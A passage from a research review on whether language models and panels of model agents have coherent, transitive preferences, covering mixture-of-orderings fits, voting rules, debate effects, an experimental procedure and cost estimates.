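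This is stronger evidence than the transitivity test. A random advantage from a label affects one pair and can't help predict another, so the gains must come from some regularity across pairs. However, the gains fit the proposed explanation less well than Chawla and colleagues suggest. They say the gains appear where the mixture finds several orderings, but it also finds several for five of the seven models on jokes and for four on populations.

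The regularity also doesn't have to be a second ordering, because two components can rank the items identically and differ only in how decisively they choose. Together they fit a curve that a single logistic model can't, and they count as two in the effective number. The comparison also leaves out the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used in 2025, which gives every outcome its own variance.

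### What the violations rule out

The violations rule out a single ordering only if the noise is independent and identically distributed. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that allowing dependence changes a model's transitivity properties. Unequal variances also change them, and the 2025 model allows unequal variances, so the test doesn't refute that model.

Unequal variances could produce the violations. For example, a single ordering in which Denver has a very large variance would reproduce most of DeepSeek-R1's answers about Denver. Each item appears in 6 per cent of the triples, so a shortfall of 0.25 in all of one item's triples would raise the average shortfall by 0.015. A few high-variance items might therefore account for many of the observed excesses.

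Some pairs may also be harder to compare. He and Natenzon describe an experiment in which prison inmates judged which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates chose it correctly 85 per cent of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, but only 67 per cent of the time when the other had a different shape. These rates violate strong transitivity, even though there is only one correct ordering.

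In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) examines how to tell hard comparisons from differing tastes. In one experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 per cent. Chocolate may be hard to compare with fruit, or everyone may be choosing consistently, with 39 per cent ranking fruit first. Si derives the patterns that each explanation allows. If people choose A over B and B over C with probability 0.9 each, differing tastes can't explain a probability of only 0.6 for A over C. A majority cycle can't come from hard comparisons alone.

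In both data sets that Si tested, differing tastes explained the violations better than hard comparisons did. But those data came from many people, whose tastes could be expected to differ. There is less reason to favour that explanation in advance for a single language model. Si's test needs only choice probabilities, so researchers could apply it to models too.

Correlated noise is harder to separate from plural orderings, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model puts children first on some occasions and doctors first on others. It might have two orderings, or it might have one set of utilities with noise that raises or lowers the utilities of all the children together. These aren't rival theories if "random utility model" is used in its broad sense, because every mixture of orderings is then a random utility model, as *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* recounts.

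Majority cycles would settle the question if the noise is normally distributed, because normal draws never produce them, whether correlated or not. Chawla and colleagues give one apparent example, in which GPT-OSS sacrifices a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly prefers sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. One triple out of 19,600 is weak evidence, because sampling noise would probably produce a few cycles anyway. Finding more cycles than expected by chance would count against the 2025 model in a way that the average shortfall does not.

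The mixture also leaves some violations of strong transitivity unexplained. OLMo 3 has a single ordering on half-lives in the mixture fit, yet its excess shortfall there is 0.077, among the largest in the study. Gemma 4 also has one ordering on moral dilemmas, with an excess of 0.033. A single Bradley–Terry ordering satisfies strong transitivity, so something other than multiple orderings must be causing these violations. The correlation between the excess and the effective number of orderings is only about 0.3 across the 27 combinations of model and task that have both figures.

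### Looking for the orderings directly

The mixture uses only the number of wins in each pair. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, criticised Regenwetter and colleagues for relying on such totals. For example, two respondents might each answer the same three questions in 100 separate blocks. The first follows the ranking ABC in 33 blocks, CAB in 33 and BCA in 34. The second chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 blocks, and makes the opposite choices in the other 34. Their totals are nearly identical, even though only the first respondent's answers within each block fit a ranking.

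Chawla and colleagues have more evidence than three totals, because the logistic curve has to fit all 1,225 pairs at once. Their tests on artificial data show that the procedure can find orderings when the data come from a mixture of orderings, but they don't show that a language model's answers come from such a mixture.

Birnbaum's remedy is to record the whole pattern of answers within each block. Asking every question twice per block also gives an estimate of the error rate. If a respondent errs with probability e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so differences in 18 per cent of blocks would imply errors in 10 per cent of answers.

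In the language-model experiment, every question is a separate query, so there are no blocks. Researchers could ask several questions in one conversation and check whether the answers follow one of the fitted orderings. However, the earlier answers would be part of the model's input and might make its later answers more consistent with them. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the components in the models' written reasoning or internal activations. No one has done this yet, so the choice data are the only evidence that the components exist.

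### Several values in one respondent

A respondent can also hold several values at once. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who judges an automated decision rule by several priorities, such as saving the most people, protecting family and treating groups fairly. Each priority ranks all possible rules consistently. The person weighs the priorities together, whereas Chawla and colleagues' mixture draws one ordering for each question.

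If a person can score each case separately on every priority, and always reaches a decision, the weighted scores add up to a single total, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can describe the person's choices exactly. Gemma 4 may therefore have any number of values behind its single ordering on moral dilemmas, as long as it always trades them off in the same way.

Some priorities can't be applied to one choice at a time. Suppose a charity has two parcels to give to Ann and Bob, and a respondent wants each of them to get one. The respondent can't say who should get the first parcel without knowing who gets the second. But if the respondent also cares very slightly about family, and Ann is a relative, the respondent will choose Ann when asked about each parcel separately. A system that learns from these answers will give Ann both parcels, which is close to the worst outcome by the respondent's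 standards. Flanigan and Si prove that, in their model, no number of pairwise questions can reveal a priority like this one, which supports both options equally. Less balanced priorities do affect the answers, and can make them cyclic even though the respondent's values never change.

Forced choices also hide indecision. A person may have no reason to prefer either option, or strong reasons on both sides, as when choosing whether to save their mother or a thousand strangers from a runaway trolley. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each decided three times who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as hedging or arguing back and forth. In one set of simulations, letting respondents report indecision reduced the error in their estimated priorities after 100 questions from 0.16 to 0.014, where the maximum possible error was 2. The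 simulated respondents reported their indecision accurately, which real ones may not. Chawla and colleagues' coin-flip term also accounts for some indecision, but it treats a model torn between two options like one that has no view.

### A single model as a baseline

These results complicate any comparison between a group and a single model. Suppose a randomly picked copy answers moral dilemmas for a group of three copies of DeepSeek-R1. The group's choice probabilities are the same as one copy's, so fitting the mixture to either would yield nearly five orderings. A researcher who studied only the group might wrongly attribute those orderings to disagreement among its members.

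Researchers therefore can't assume that a single model has one ordering when they use it as a baseline for a group. Before they attribute several orderings to the group, they need to fit the same mixture to each member alone, on the same questions. The number of orderings may also differ by task. Gemma 4 comes close to a single ordering on moral dilemmas, but its judgements of jokes fit a mixture of about three.

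## What it takes to fit a utility function to a collective

No published study appears to have fitted a Thurstonian model to a group's own choices over a broad list of outcomes, but several recent studies supply parts of the method.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had the same agents choose first alone and then in pairs. Each of the 800 agents, all instances of one Llama model, picked one of nine places to forage. The more distant places offered larger rewards but a higher risk of predator attack. In the paired trials, each member picked a place and the pair went to the midpoint between the two. Okada and colleagues fitted utility models to each member but not to the pair. A utility function fitted to the midpoints of a bold agent and a cautious one would probably describe a moderate forager, even though neither agent is moderate.

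Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data*, do define utilities for a team. In their negotiation tasks, each option pays each member a known number of points. They model the team's utility for an option o as

U(o) = β(θ₁S₁(o) + θ₂S₂(o) + … + θₙSₙ(o)),

where S₁(o) is the first member's reward, θ₁ is that member's influence, and β is how sharply the team distinguishes between options. This is a weighted sum like the one in Harsanyi's theorem, with influence as the weights. The fitting estimates the weights, but the task fixes the rewards, so the model has no room for a team preference that comes from anywhere else.

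Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) studied group discussion and forced choices separately in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*. Agents with clinic roles discussed how important waiting times and overtime were, and rated them from 1 to 9. Other agents, in the roles of patient, physician and operations staff, chose alone between ways of running an emergency department. Only these choices were used to fit a model.

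Mazeika and colleagues put 12,746 forced choices to their simulated panels of citizens, which might well be enough to fit a utility function, but they report no utilities for the panels themselves. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) scores the final output of groups on 56 values, using ten yes-or-no questions per value. A group can say yes to both social power and true friendship, so these scores don't show which it would give up for the other. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares models alone with models in pairs and threes, but it measures how acceptable they find harmful acts in moral dilemmas.

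### Who answers for the group

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) sorts the ways a group can settle on one answer into voting, consensus and a decision by a judge. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) take the median of the members' final responses when the members are equals, and the leader's choice when there is a leader. With two options and an odd number of members, the median is the majority vote. The midpoint that Okada and colleagues use has no equivalent here, because there is no halfway point between two unrelated options.

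In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a representative agent reads all the members' responses and merges them into one conclusion. When the members are split, the representative may use its own ranking of the options. Researchers could check for this by having a different model write the conclusions from the same responses. If the fitted utilities change, they partly reflect the representative's preferences.

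Under a consensus rule, some discussions end in deadlock. Dropping those questions would remove the pairs of options on which members disagree most, and so probably make the group look more coherent than it is. A fallback rule chosen in advance, such as a vote after three rounds, avoids this.

### Keeping the chooser the same

Mazeika and colleagues drew six new citizens for every question. This is a sensible way to estimate what a population thinks, but the chooser changes from one question to the next, so variances fitted to the data would mix differences between panels with uncertainty within a panel. The number of members also has to stay fixed. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that the effects of interaction change nonlinearly with group size, so utilities fitted to a group of three may not hold for a group of thirty.

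Memory causes more trouble because maximum likelihood fitting treats the answers as independent. Suppose a group with no memory would pick the kayak over ten dollars 60 per cent of the time. If the group instead remembers its first answer and repeats it, asking ten times produces ten identical answers. The group then looks completely decisive, even though the ten answers contain no more information than one. Memory can also hide cycles, because a group that recalls choosing A over B and B over C may choose A over C just to be consistent.

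The simplest remedy is to restart every member with only its role and instructions before each question. For a team that has worked together for days, this would erase the notes and finished work that arguably make it the team it is. Researchers could instead save the team's complete state at one moment and start every question from a copy. The utilities would then describe the team at that moment, and researchers could check whether they last by repeating the questions from a later saved state.

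### What the question means to a group

Many of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used begin with "You", as in "You receive a kayak." A single model can take "you" to mean itself, but in a group of seven, one member may imagine seven kayaks, another a kayak for the group and a third a kayak for itself alone. "You become the Chief Technology Officer of Google" is even harder to apply to a group, because only one member can have the job. Members who interpret the wording differently would be voting on different outcomes, and their disagreement would look like a difference in preferences. Outcomes about the wider world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, avoid most of this ambiguity. The other outcomes need explicit wording, such as "the group receives one kayak to share", and each member has to see the same wording when it answers alone.

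The order of the options also matters more in a group, because voting can amplify an order bias. In the emergency department study, the choices depended largely on which option came first. Boresta and colleagues found evidence in only two of six combinations of model and role that differences in waiting times and opening hours improved predictions beyond order alone. Suppose nine copies vote, and each picks the kayak with probability 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, an average of 0.6. If all nine see the same order, the majority picks the kayak 55 per cent of the time, averaged over both orders. If each copy sees its own random order, the majority does so 73 per cent of the time. Separate orders are therefore better for a voting panel, but members who discuss the options would have to refer to them by description, because "A" would mean different things to different members.

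Researchers also have to decide whether they are studying what the group says or what it does. Zhou and Ackerman found that single models didn't work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. The gap between stated preferences and effort may be wider in a group, because the member that answers the question may not be the one that does the work. The lead of an orchestrated team might say that the team prefers one project while the helpers spend their time on another. To study actions, researchers could give the team two jobs and only enough time for one, then record which it finishes.

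### A procedure

An experiment that deals with these problems could go as follows:

1. Fix the models, the number of members, their roles and instructions, the rounds of discussion, the decision rule and the fallback for deadlock.
2. Write outcomes that mean the same to every member, and draw up one list of pairs.
3. Put each pair to the group ten times in each order, restarting the group before every run.
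4. Put the same pairs to each member alone, in the same role and the same number of times.
5. Set aside a fifth of the pairs, and fit the same kind of utility model to the group and to each member on the rest.
6. Predict the choices on the pairs set aside, and score both the winners and the probabilities.

Because step 2 uses a shared list, it can't use the usual form of adaptive selection, which would choose different pairs for the group and for each member. With different pairs, the group could score worse than its members only because its questions were harder.

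### Four comparisons

The group's score means little without a baseline. The most obvious baseline is one member alone, but the group uses far more computation. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a group's performance by that of the best single agent with the same total budget. Preferences have no performance score, so this ratio can't be applied to them, but the single member can still be given the group's total budget. A member that reasons alone for as long as the whole debate lasts might become just as consistent as the group.

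**A vote among independent members** shows how much of the result comes from counting votes, which changes apparent consistency even without discussion. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses this comparison to test whether discussion makes groups more accurate. The comparison requires no new questions here, because researchers can count one stored answer from each member as a vote.

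A third comparison is **a prediction computed from the members' utilities**. For a group that votes, each member's utilities give the probability that it chooses each option in a pair, and these probabilities give the chance that each option wins a majority. A debate has no such formula, but researchers can estimate each member's influence, as Zhang and colleagues do. They can fit the estimates to some of the group's choices and test the resulting prediction on the held-out ones. Si asks whether a population's choice probabilities could be a weighted average of the choice rules of some set of individuals. In this comparison, researchers have already measured the individuals, so only the weights are unknown. If the members' utilities predict the held-out choices as well as the group's own utilities do, researchers don't need to attribute separate preferences to the group. For a fair comparison,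 the members' utilities must be precise, because noise in them would also make the prediction worse.

Finally, researchers could check the scoring method on **a deliberately divided group**, with three members instructed to hold rankings that produce a cycle under majority vote. If a single utility function appears to fit this group nearly as well as the others, the scoring is too lenient. Instructions can create real differences between copies of a model. In the foraging task, agents with a cautious persona chose place 3.1 on average when alone, and those with a risk-loving persona chose place 7.2. Discussion can erase such differences, so researchers would still need to check that they persist.

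### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A group of three considers three outcomes: the discovery of a new species, an athlete's world record and a carbon tax. Fitting a utility function to each member separately gives mean utilities, in that order, of 1, 0.5 and 0 for member 1, 1, 0 and 0.5 for member 2, and 0.5, 0 and 1 for member 3. Every variance is 0.5. The last two rows show two possible results when the group discusses each pair before deciding.

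| Chooser (invented data) | Species over record | Record over tax | Species over tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Member 2 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Member 3 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Majority vote predicted from members | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Group, result X | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Group, result Y | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

In result X, the group ranks the options as the members' votes predict and is slightly more decisive. In result Y, it prefers the record to the new species, although every member, choosing alone, prefers the species. A utility function fits both results almost perfectly (for Y, the means are 0.2 for the species, 1 for the record and 0 for the tax), so goodness of fit can't distinguish them, but comparing the group with its members can. No weighted sum of the members' utilities produces Y unless some weight is negative, because all three members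 give the species a higher utility than the record.

One such reversal could be an accident, and it is easy to fit a utility function to three outcomes. The evidence would be stronger if the group showed many reversals across a long list of outcomes, and if utilities fitted to some of its choices correctly predicted reversals on pairs it hadn't yet compared.

Even then, the discussion may have raised a point that no member had thought of. To find out, researchers could show one member the transcript without the group's conclusion and ask it to choose alone. If it now picks the record about as often as the group does, reading the arguments is enough for a single member to adopt the preference. If it still picks the species, and the reversal appears only when the members interact, it becomes more plausible that the preference exists only at the group level. Researchers would still need interventions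 to test whether that preference guides the group in other situations.

### What it would cost

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs. Asking about each pair ten times in each order takes 2,495,000 answers, and each answer requires a full run of the group. If three members debate for three rounds, a run takes nine replies, so the group needs about 22.5 million replies. Questioning the three members separately adds about 7.5 million. The table assumes an illustrative price of a tenth of a cent per reply. Real debates would cost more, since for each later reply the model must read everything said so far.

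| Design | Pairs | Group runs | Replies, including members alone | Cost at \$0.001 per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 outcomes, every pair | 124,750 | 2,495,000 | 29.9 million | \$29,940 |
| 500 outcomes, 20 partners each | 5,000 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | \$1,200 |
| 50 outcomes, every pair | 1,225 | 24,500 | 294,000 | \$294 |

A deliberately divided group of the same size would double these figures. The middle design seems the best value because it asks about only 4 per cent of the pairs but keeps the long list, which gives the model more chances to fail.

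Small debating groups are therefore practical to study, but large working teams are much harder. The team of 1,000 agents that Martin describes took 28.7 hours to reproduce its proof. If every answer required a job of that length, even the smallest design in the table would take 80 years to run one job after another. Researchers could put short questions to a saved copy of such a team, but they would then be studying the team's stated preferences rather than how it works.

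## How counting votes changes the consistency of model panels

In the simplest collective, the members answer separately and a rule combines their answers into one choice. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) reviewed 52 systems of cooperating language models in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* and found that most either let one agent make the final decision or counted the agents' first choices.

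### From ballots to a group preference

With only two options, the standard rules for counting ranked ballots all reduce to majority vote. They differ when each member ranks the whole list in advance and the panel answers every question from those ballots. Suppose a panel has eleven members, and five rank three outcomes ABC, four rank them BCA and two rank them CAB.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
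|---|---|---|
| Majority on each pair | Each member has one vote per pair | A over B (7–4), B over C (9–2), C over A (6–5) |
| Ranked pairs | Accept the pairwise results from the largest majority down, skipping any that would complete a cycle | A, B, C |
| Instant runoff | Drop the outcome with the fewest first choices, pass its votes on, repeat | A, B, C |
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second | B, A, C |
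| Average score | Each member scores every outcome from 0 to 10 | Depends on the scores for second choices |
| Weighted majority | Some members' votes count for more | Depends on the weights |

If every member gives 10 points to its first choice and 0 to its last, A has the highest average score when second choices get 1 point, and B has the highest when they get 9. Weighting the votes can remove the cycle. If the votes of the five members who rank the outcomes A, B, C count one and a half times, A beats C by 7.5 to 6 and the panel also ranks the outcomes A, B, C.

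Ranked pairs, instant runoff and average scores always produce a ranking, as the Borda count does, so a utility function will fit the panel's choices perfectly as long as the ballots stay fixed, however much the members disagree. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that a single model's preferences are also always transitive if they come from comparing average scores, but may not be if the model compares the texts in pairs. A researcher therefore needs to know which rule produced the choices before interpreting a good fit.

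Researchers can also estimate the weights from the votes. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) fit Bradley–Terry scores to text comparisons made by a "jury" of language models. They show that pooling all the jurors' probabilities gives the same scores as averaging them first. The pooled fit therefore treats the jury as if a randomly picked member answered for it, and ranks the texts by their average Borda scores.

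To allow for jurors of different quality, Qian and colleagues give each juror k its own noise level, σₖ:

P(juror k picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB)/σₖ).

A juror with a small σ distinguishes sharply between texts, while one with a large σ answers almost at random. The model can be fitted without correct answers. On standard tests of text quality, it ranked texts better than plain averaging, and the jurors with small σ tended to be those whose choices formed few cycles.

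The formula assumes that all the jurors share one set of scores and differ only in noise, which is less safe to assume for questions of value. If one juror's ranking were exactly the reverse of the others', the model's best fit would give that juror a very large σ and predict an even split on every pair, as it would for a juror with no preferences.

### Comparing the rules on questions with right answers

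Zhao and colleagues compared ten decision methods, mostly on panels of ten copies of one model. The copies ranked the answers to multiple-choice exam questions. On MMLU, one GPT-4 ballot picked at random was correct 75.6 per cent of the time. Counting first choices raised this to 82.5 per cent, and five other ranked rules, including Borda and ranked pairs, each reached 81.9 per cent. For the three models with 70 to 110 billion parameters, no ranked rule gained more than 0.6 percentage points over a random ballot.

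Whether the panel voted mattered more than which ranked rule it used, and for some models even voting made little difference. One would expect this if copies of a model mostly agree. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single-model panels and only questions with a correct answer. They suggest a future benchmark to measure how well a group's decision represents its members' preferences.

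### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether mixing models from different companies gives more independent votes. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

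Individually, the judges were right 64 to 72 per cent of the time. Kohli then simulated nine judges with the same error patterns who voted independently. To account for hard items, the simulation let each judge's error rates vary with how much people had disagreed about an item. It predicted that the majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time. The real panel reached 72.0 per cent, and the best single judge 71.8.

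The panel fell short because the judges tended to be wrong about the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time. Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Hard items account for only 7 per cent of the gap between 72 and 94, or 13.5 per cent if the simulation distinguishes ten levels of difficulty instead of three.

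That last figure depends on Kohli's measure of difficulty, which is how much people disagree about an item. Some items that people find easy may be hard for every language model. The judges would still share their errors, but the cause could be the items as much as a common way of thinking. Some of the "errors" may also be defensible readings that only a minority of people chose. That second problem doesn't affect a further test, in which the judges picked the better of two chatbot responses and each pair had a fixed correct answer. The panel scored 92.7 per cent against a predicted 99.5, and its nine votes were worth 1.99.

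Using judges from different companies helped little. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and the three most similar pairs of judges all paired models from different companies. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the score on the sentence task only from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent, even though the weights were calculated using the correct answers.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (*When Agents Disagree*, 2026) suggest that a panel needs a different kind of evidence, because voting rules and judges all work from answers the agents reached in the same way. Their agents diagnose artificial patients by reasoning from symptoms to diseases. A separate procedure reasons backwards, from each candidate disease to the symptoms it would cause. The backward estimate was often the least accurate when used alone, but combining it with the agents' answers gave the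 best results of the methods they tried, especially where the agents disagreed.

### Borrowed coherence

Shared errors make a panel less accurate but may make it more consistent. Kohli's judges ran at temperature 0, so most of their errors would probably recur if they saw the same items again. If preferences behave like these judgements, panel members share much of one ordering, including its oddities, and the panel behaves much like a panel of copies of one model, even though its members come from different companies.

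Majority cycles are also rare when members share orderings. With three members and three outcomes, cycles occur 5.6 per cent of the time if rankings are random, but only 0.6 per cent of the time if each member holds a common ranking with probability 0.8 and a random one otherwise. The rate falls because the members already mostly agree, so voting reconciles almost no disagreement.

It is uncertain whether value questions produce as much overlap as sentence pairs, but Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities of more capable models resemble one another. A coherent panel of such models is therefore weak evidence of group-level coherence. Coherence would be more surprising in a panel whose members had clearly different utilities when fitted separately.

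### Cycles in single judges

Voting can remove cycles only if the individual members' preferences contain them. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two models compare chatbot responses to 805 instructions. For a given trio of chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4 to 8 per cent of the instructions, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21 to 23 per cent, not far from the rate expected from random choices, and the quality of the chatbots made little difference. Bias towards one position in the prompt caused some of the intransitivity in both judges.

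Later work shows how much the figures depend on what researchers count:

- **Cycles per triple.** Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. When the models judged coherence, 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples formed cycles.
- **Articles with at least one cycle.** In the same data, this share was 33 to 50 per cent. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a rate of 0.8 per cent, spread evenly, would put a cycle in about a third of the articles.
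- **Cycles among firm preferences.** Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, counted a triple only if the judge chose the same winner in both presentation orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7 per cent of these triples were cyclic.

Zarei and colleagues' filter removes most of the difficult cases, so their figure is less reassuring than it looks. Swapping the order within a pair reversed the verdict on 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, and in the worst settings fewer than 165 of 800 triples passed the filter. The judges had a clear order where their preferences were firm, but on many triples they had no firm preferences to test.

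### Whether panels remove cycles or create them

In theory, voting can make a panel more consistent than its members if they differ by chance, or less consistent if they hold different rankings. Measuring the net effect would require counting cycles in both the panel's majority choices and its members' own choices, and none of the studies here reports this comparison.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, come close to testing whether pooling preferences removes cycles. When GPT-4o was the only judge, its preferences contained at least one cycle in 64 per cent of sets of ten answers to programming problems and 38 per cent of sets of answers to mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues then pooled the preferences of three small models and deleted the weakest preferences until no cycle remained. The deletion guarantees a final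 ranking without cycles, so the ranking isn't evidence that pooling removed them. Some cycles probably survived the pooling, because the deletion raised the accuracy of the selected answers to the programming problems from 69.3 to 70.7 per cent.

Voting should help least when panel members are inconsistent on the same comparisons. Gupta and Kumar found some evidence of such overlap. Their four judges also scored the summaries, and different judges' scores tended to be unreliable for the same articles on fluency, factual consistency and relevance. The overlap was weak for coherence. Gupta and Kumar did not check whether the judges' cycles also coincided.

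Xu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that combining many judgements can remove cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 chatbots contained cycles on single instructions, but none remained when the preferences were averaged over all the instructions. Averaging in effect counts the preference on each instruction as a vote. The cycles presumably cancelled out because some chatbots really are better across most instructions. A panel divided over values may have no such common ranking.

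*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compares language models by majority vote, with the models as candidates and metrics such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters. The votes produced a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark. In formal logic, for instance, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length.

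The count of 51 overstates the problem, because it includes any subject with even one cycle. The benchmark covers 23 models, which make 1,771 triples, and a majority vote over three random rankings of these models would produce about 98 cycles on average. Gordienko and colleagues also looked for orderly disagreement, in which the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks them lower the further they are from its top model on either side. Majority vote then produces no cycles. The disagreement was orderly in every subject for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics.

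Replacing majority vote with average ranks (the Borda count) removed the cycles but made the rankings unstable. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others. Adding Llama 2 to the world history ranking moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had ranked above.

Small comparisons can easily miss all of this. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) reports no cycles among four language models, and reports that Bradley–Terry, Borda and ranked pairs give the same ranking on the cleanest part of its data. But with four models, there are only four triples to check for cycles.

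Metrics conflict because making a model smaller can make it faster but less accurate. Similar language models have no such reason to disagree, so the benchmark results are weak evidence about a panel of near-copies. They may be more relevant to a panel whose members have different jobs. If one member judges plans by cost, another by speed and a third by quality, their rankings could conflict much as the metrics do.

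### Being right and being consistent

Most studies of panels score them against correct answers, but that score can rise while consistency falls. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, tested ten models with and without step-by-step reasoning. When DeepSeek's chat model reasoned before comparing summaries, its agreement with human ratings rose from 72.7 to 74.9 per cent, but the share of five-summary sets it compared without a cycle fell from 93.1 to 79.4 per cent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also found that reasoning made pairwise judgements more accurate and less transitive. Newer models may differ, since Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made most of the ones they tested more consistent. A panel can also be perfectly consistent but useless, as it would be if every member ranked the answers alphabetically.

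The two goals also require treating minority votes differently. At most one of two conflicting answers to an exam question is right, so a voting rule works as intended when it overrules a member who is wrong. But if members disagree about whether a carbon tax matters more than a new species, overruling the minority hides a difference that the fit was supposed to detect.

*EigenBench* (2025) is one of the few methods that combine models' votes on questions without a right answer. One model judges which of two other models' responses better follows a written set of values. EigenBench fits a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties to many such judgements to estimate how often each judge favours each model's responses. It then weights each model's vote by how highly the whole group rates that model, with those ratings weighted in the same way, and gives each model a single score for the population.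 Because a model's influence depends on the group's approval, a model with unusual values tends to have little influence, and the scores may overstate how much the population agrees.

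## How debate, repeated interaction and organised teams change what a group chooses

The members of a voting panel never see each other's answers. When members debate, play repeated games or divide up a job, the group may choose something that a count of their separate answers would not predict. Several experiments have compared the same models alone and together, and most found such a difference. These experiments show how far interaction can move a group's choices, but none tested transitivity over a broad set of outcomes, so they don't establish whether a utility function fits an interacting group. The cause of a shift is harder to identify, because it may be a preference that the group would carry into other situations, or it may be a different prompt, a narrower role or another decision rule.

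### Debate on questions with right answers

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of voting. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, read answers from other copies, and revised their own over two, three or five rounds. A majority vote then decided the final answer. All nine debate formats, which differed in the number of rounds and in who read whose answers, did worse on average than a vote without discussion. One copy of Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) got 72 per cent of the answers right, a vote without discussion got 77, and the best debate format got 74. For Llama 3.1 (8 billion), the figures were 62, 72 and 70.

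Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every option and adds one for each answer it reads. Suppose an agent's tally is 7 for a kayak and 3 for ten dollars, so it picks the kayak with probability 0.7. It then reads five answers, each of which is for the kayak with probability 0.7. On average, this adds 3.5 to the kayak's tally and 1.5 to the other, giving 10.5 and 4.5, so the average probability of picking the kayak is still 0.7. The probability may rise or fall in a single debate, but these changes average out over many debates. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

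If real debates worked like this, discussion would undo some of the decisiveness that voting adds. When five copies each pick the kayak independently with probability 0.7, a majority picks it 84 per cent of the time. If they first talked until all five agreed, they would settle on it only 70 per cent of the time, as often as one copy would. The fitted utilities would keep their order, but the gaps between them would be smaller than after a plain vote.

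The theory assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. Almost all the evidence for it comes from questions with a correct answer. One of the seven benchmarks concerns preferences, with the model picking the better of two chatbot responses, but every method scored between 44 and 54 per cent, too close to guessing to show much.

The rule that ends a debate can affect a group's choice more than the debate itself. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) gave three agents with different expert personas the same questions under seven decision rules. On murder mysteries, groups that voted were right about 55 per cent of the time, while groups that talked until enough members agreed were right 28 per cent of the time. On questions of knowledge, consensus did slightly better. The length of discussion also differed, because agents could not vote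 until they had talked for three rounds, whereas consensus groups stopped after 1.4 rounds on average. Longer discussion probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, since accuracy fell slightly in a separate test on another benchmark when Kaesberg and colleagues added rounds before the vote.

One of the seven rules, approval voting, lets members vote for as many answers as they like. It failed to produce a decision in 59 per cent of cases, because the agents often approved everything. If a group did this in a forced choice between a kayak and ten dollars, it would look indifferent, although its members had approved both options only to be agreeable.

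The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) describes a debate system called Auto-Arena in which a committee of judge models, rather than the debaters, votes on the outcome. Utilities fitted to these verdicts would therefore describe the committee.

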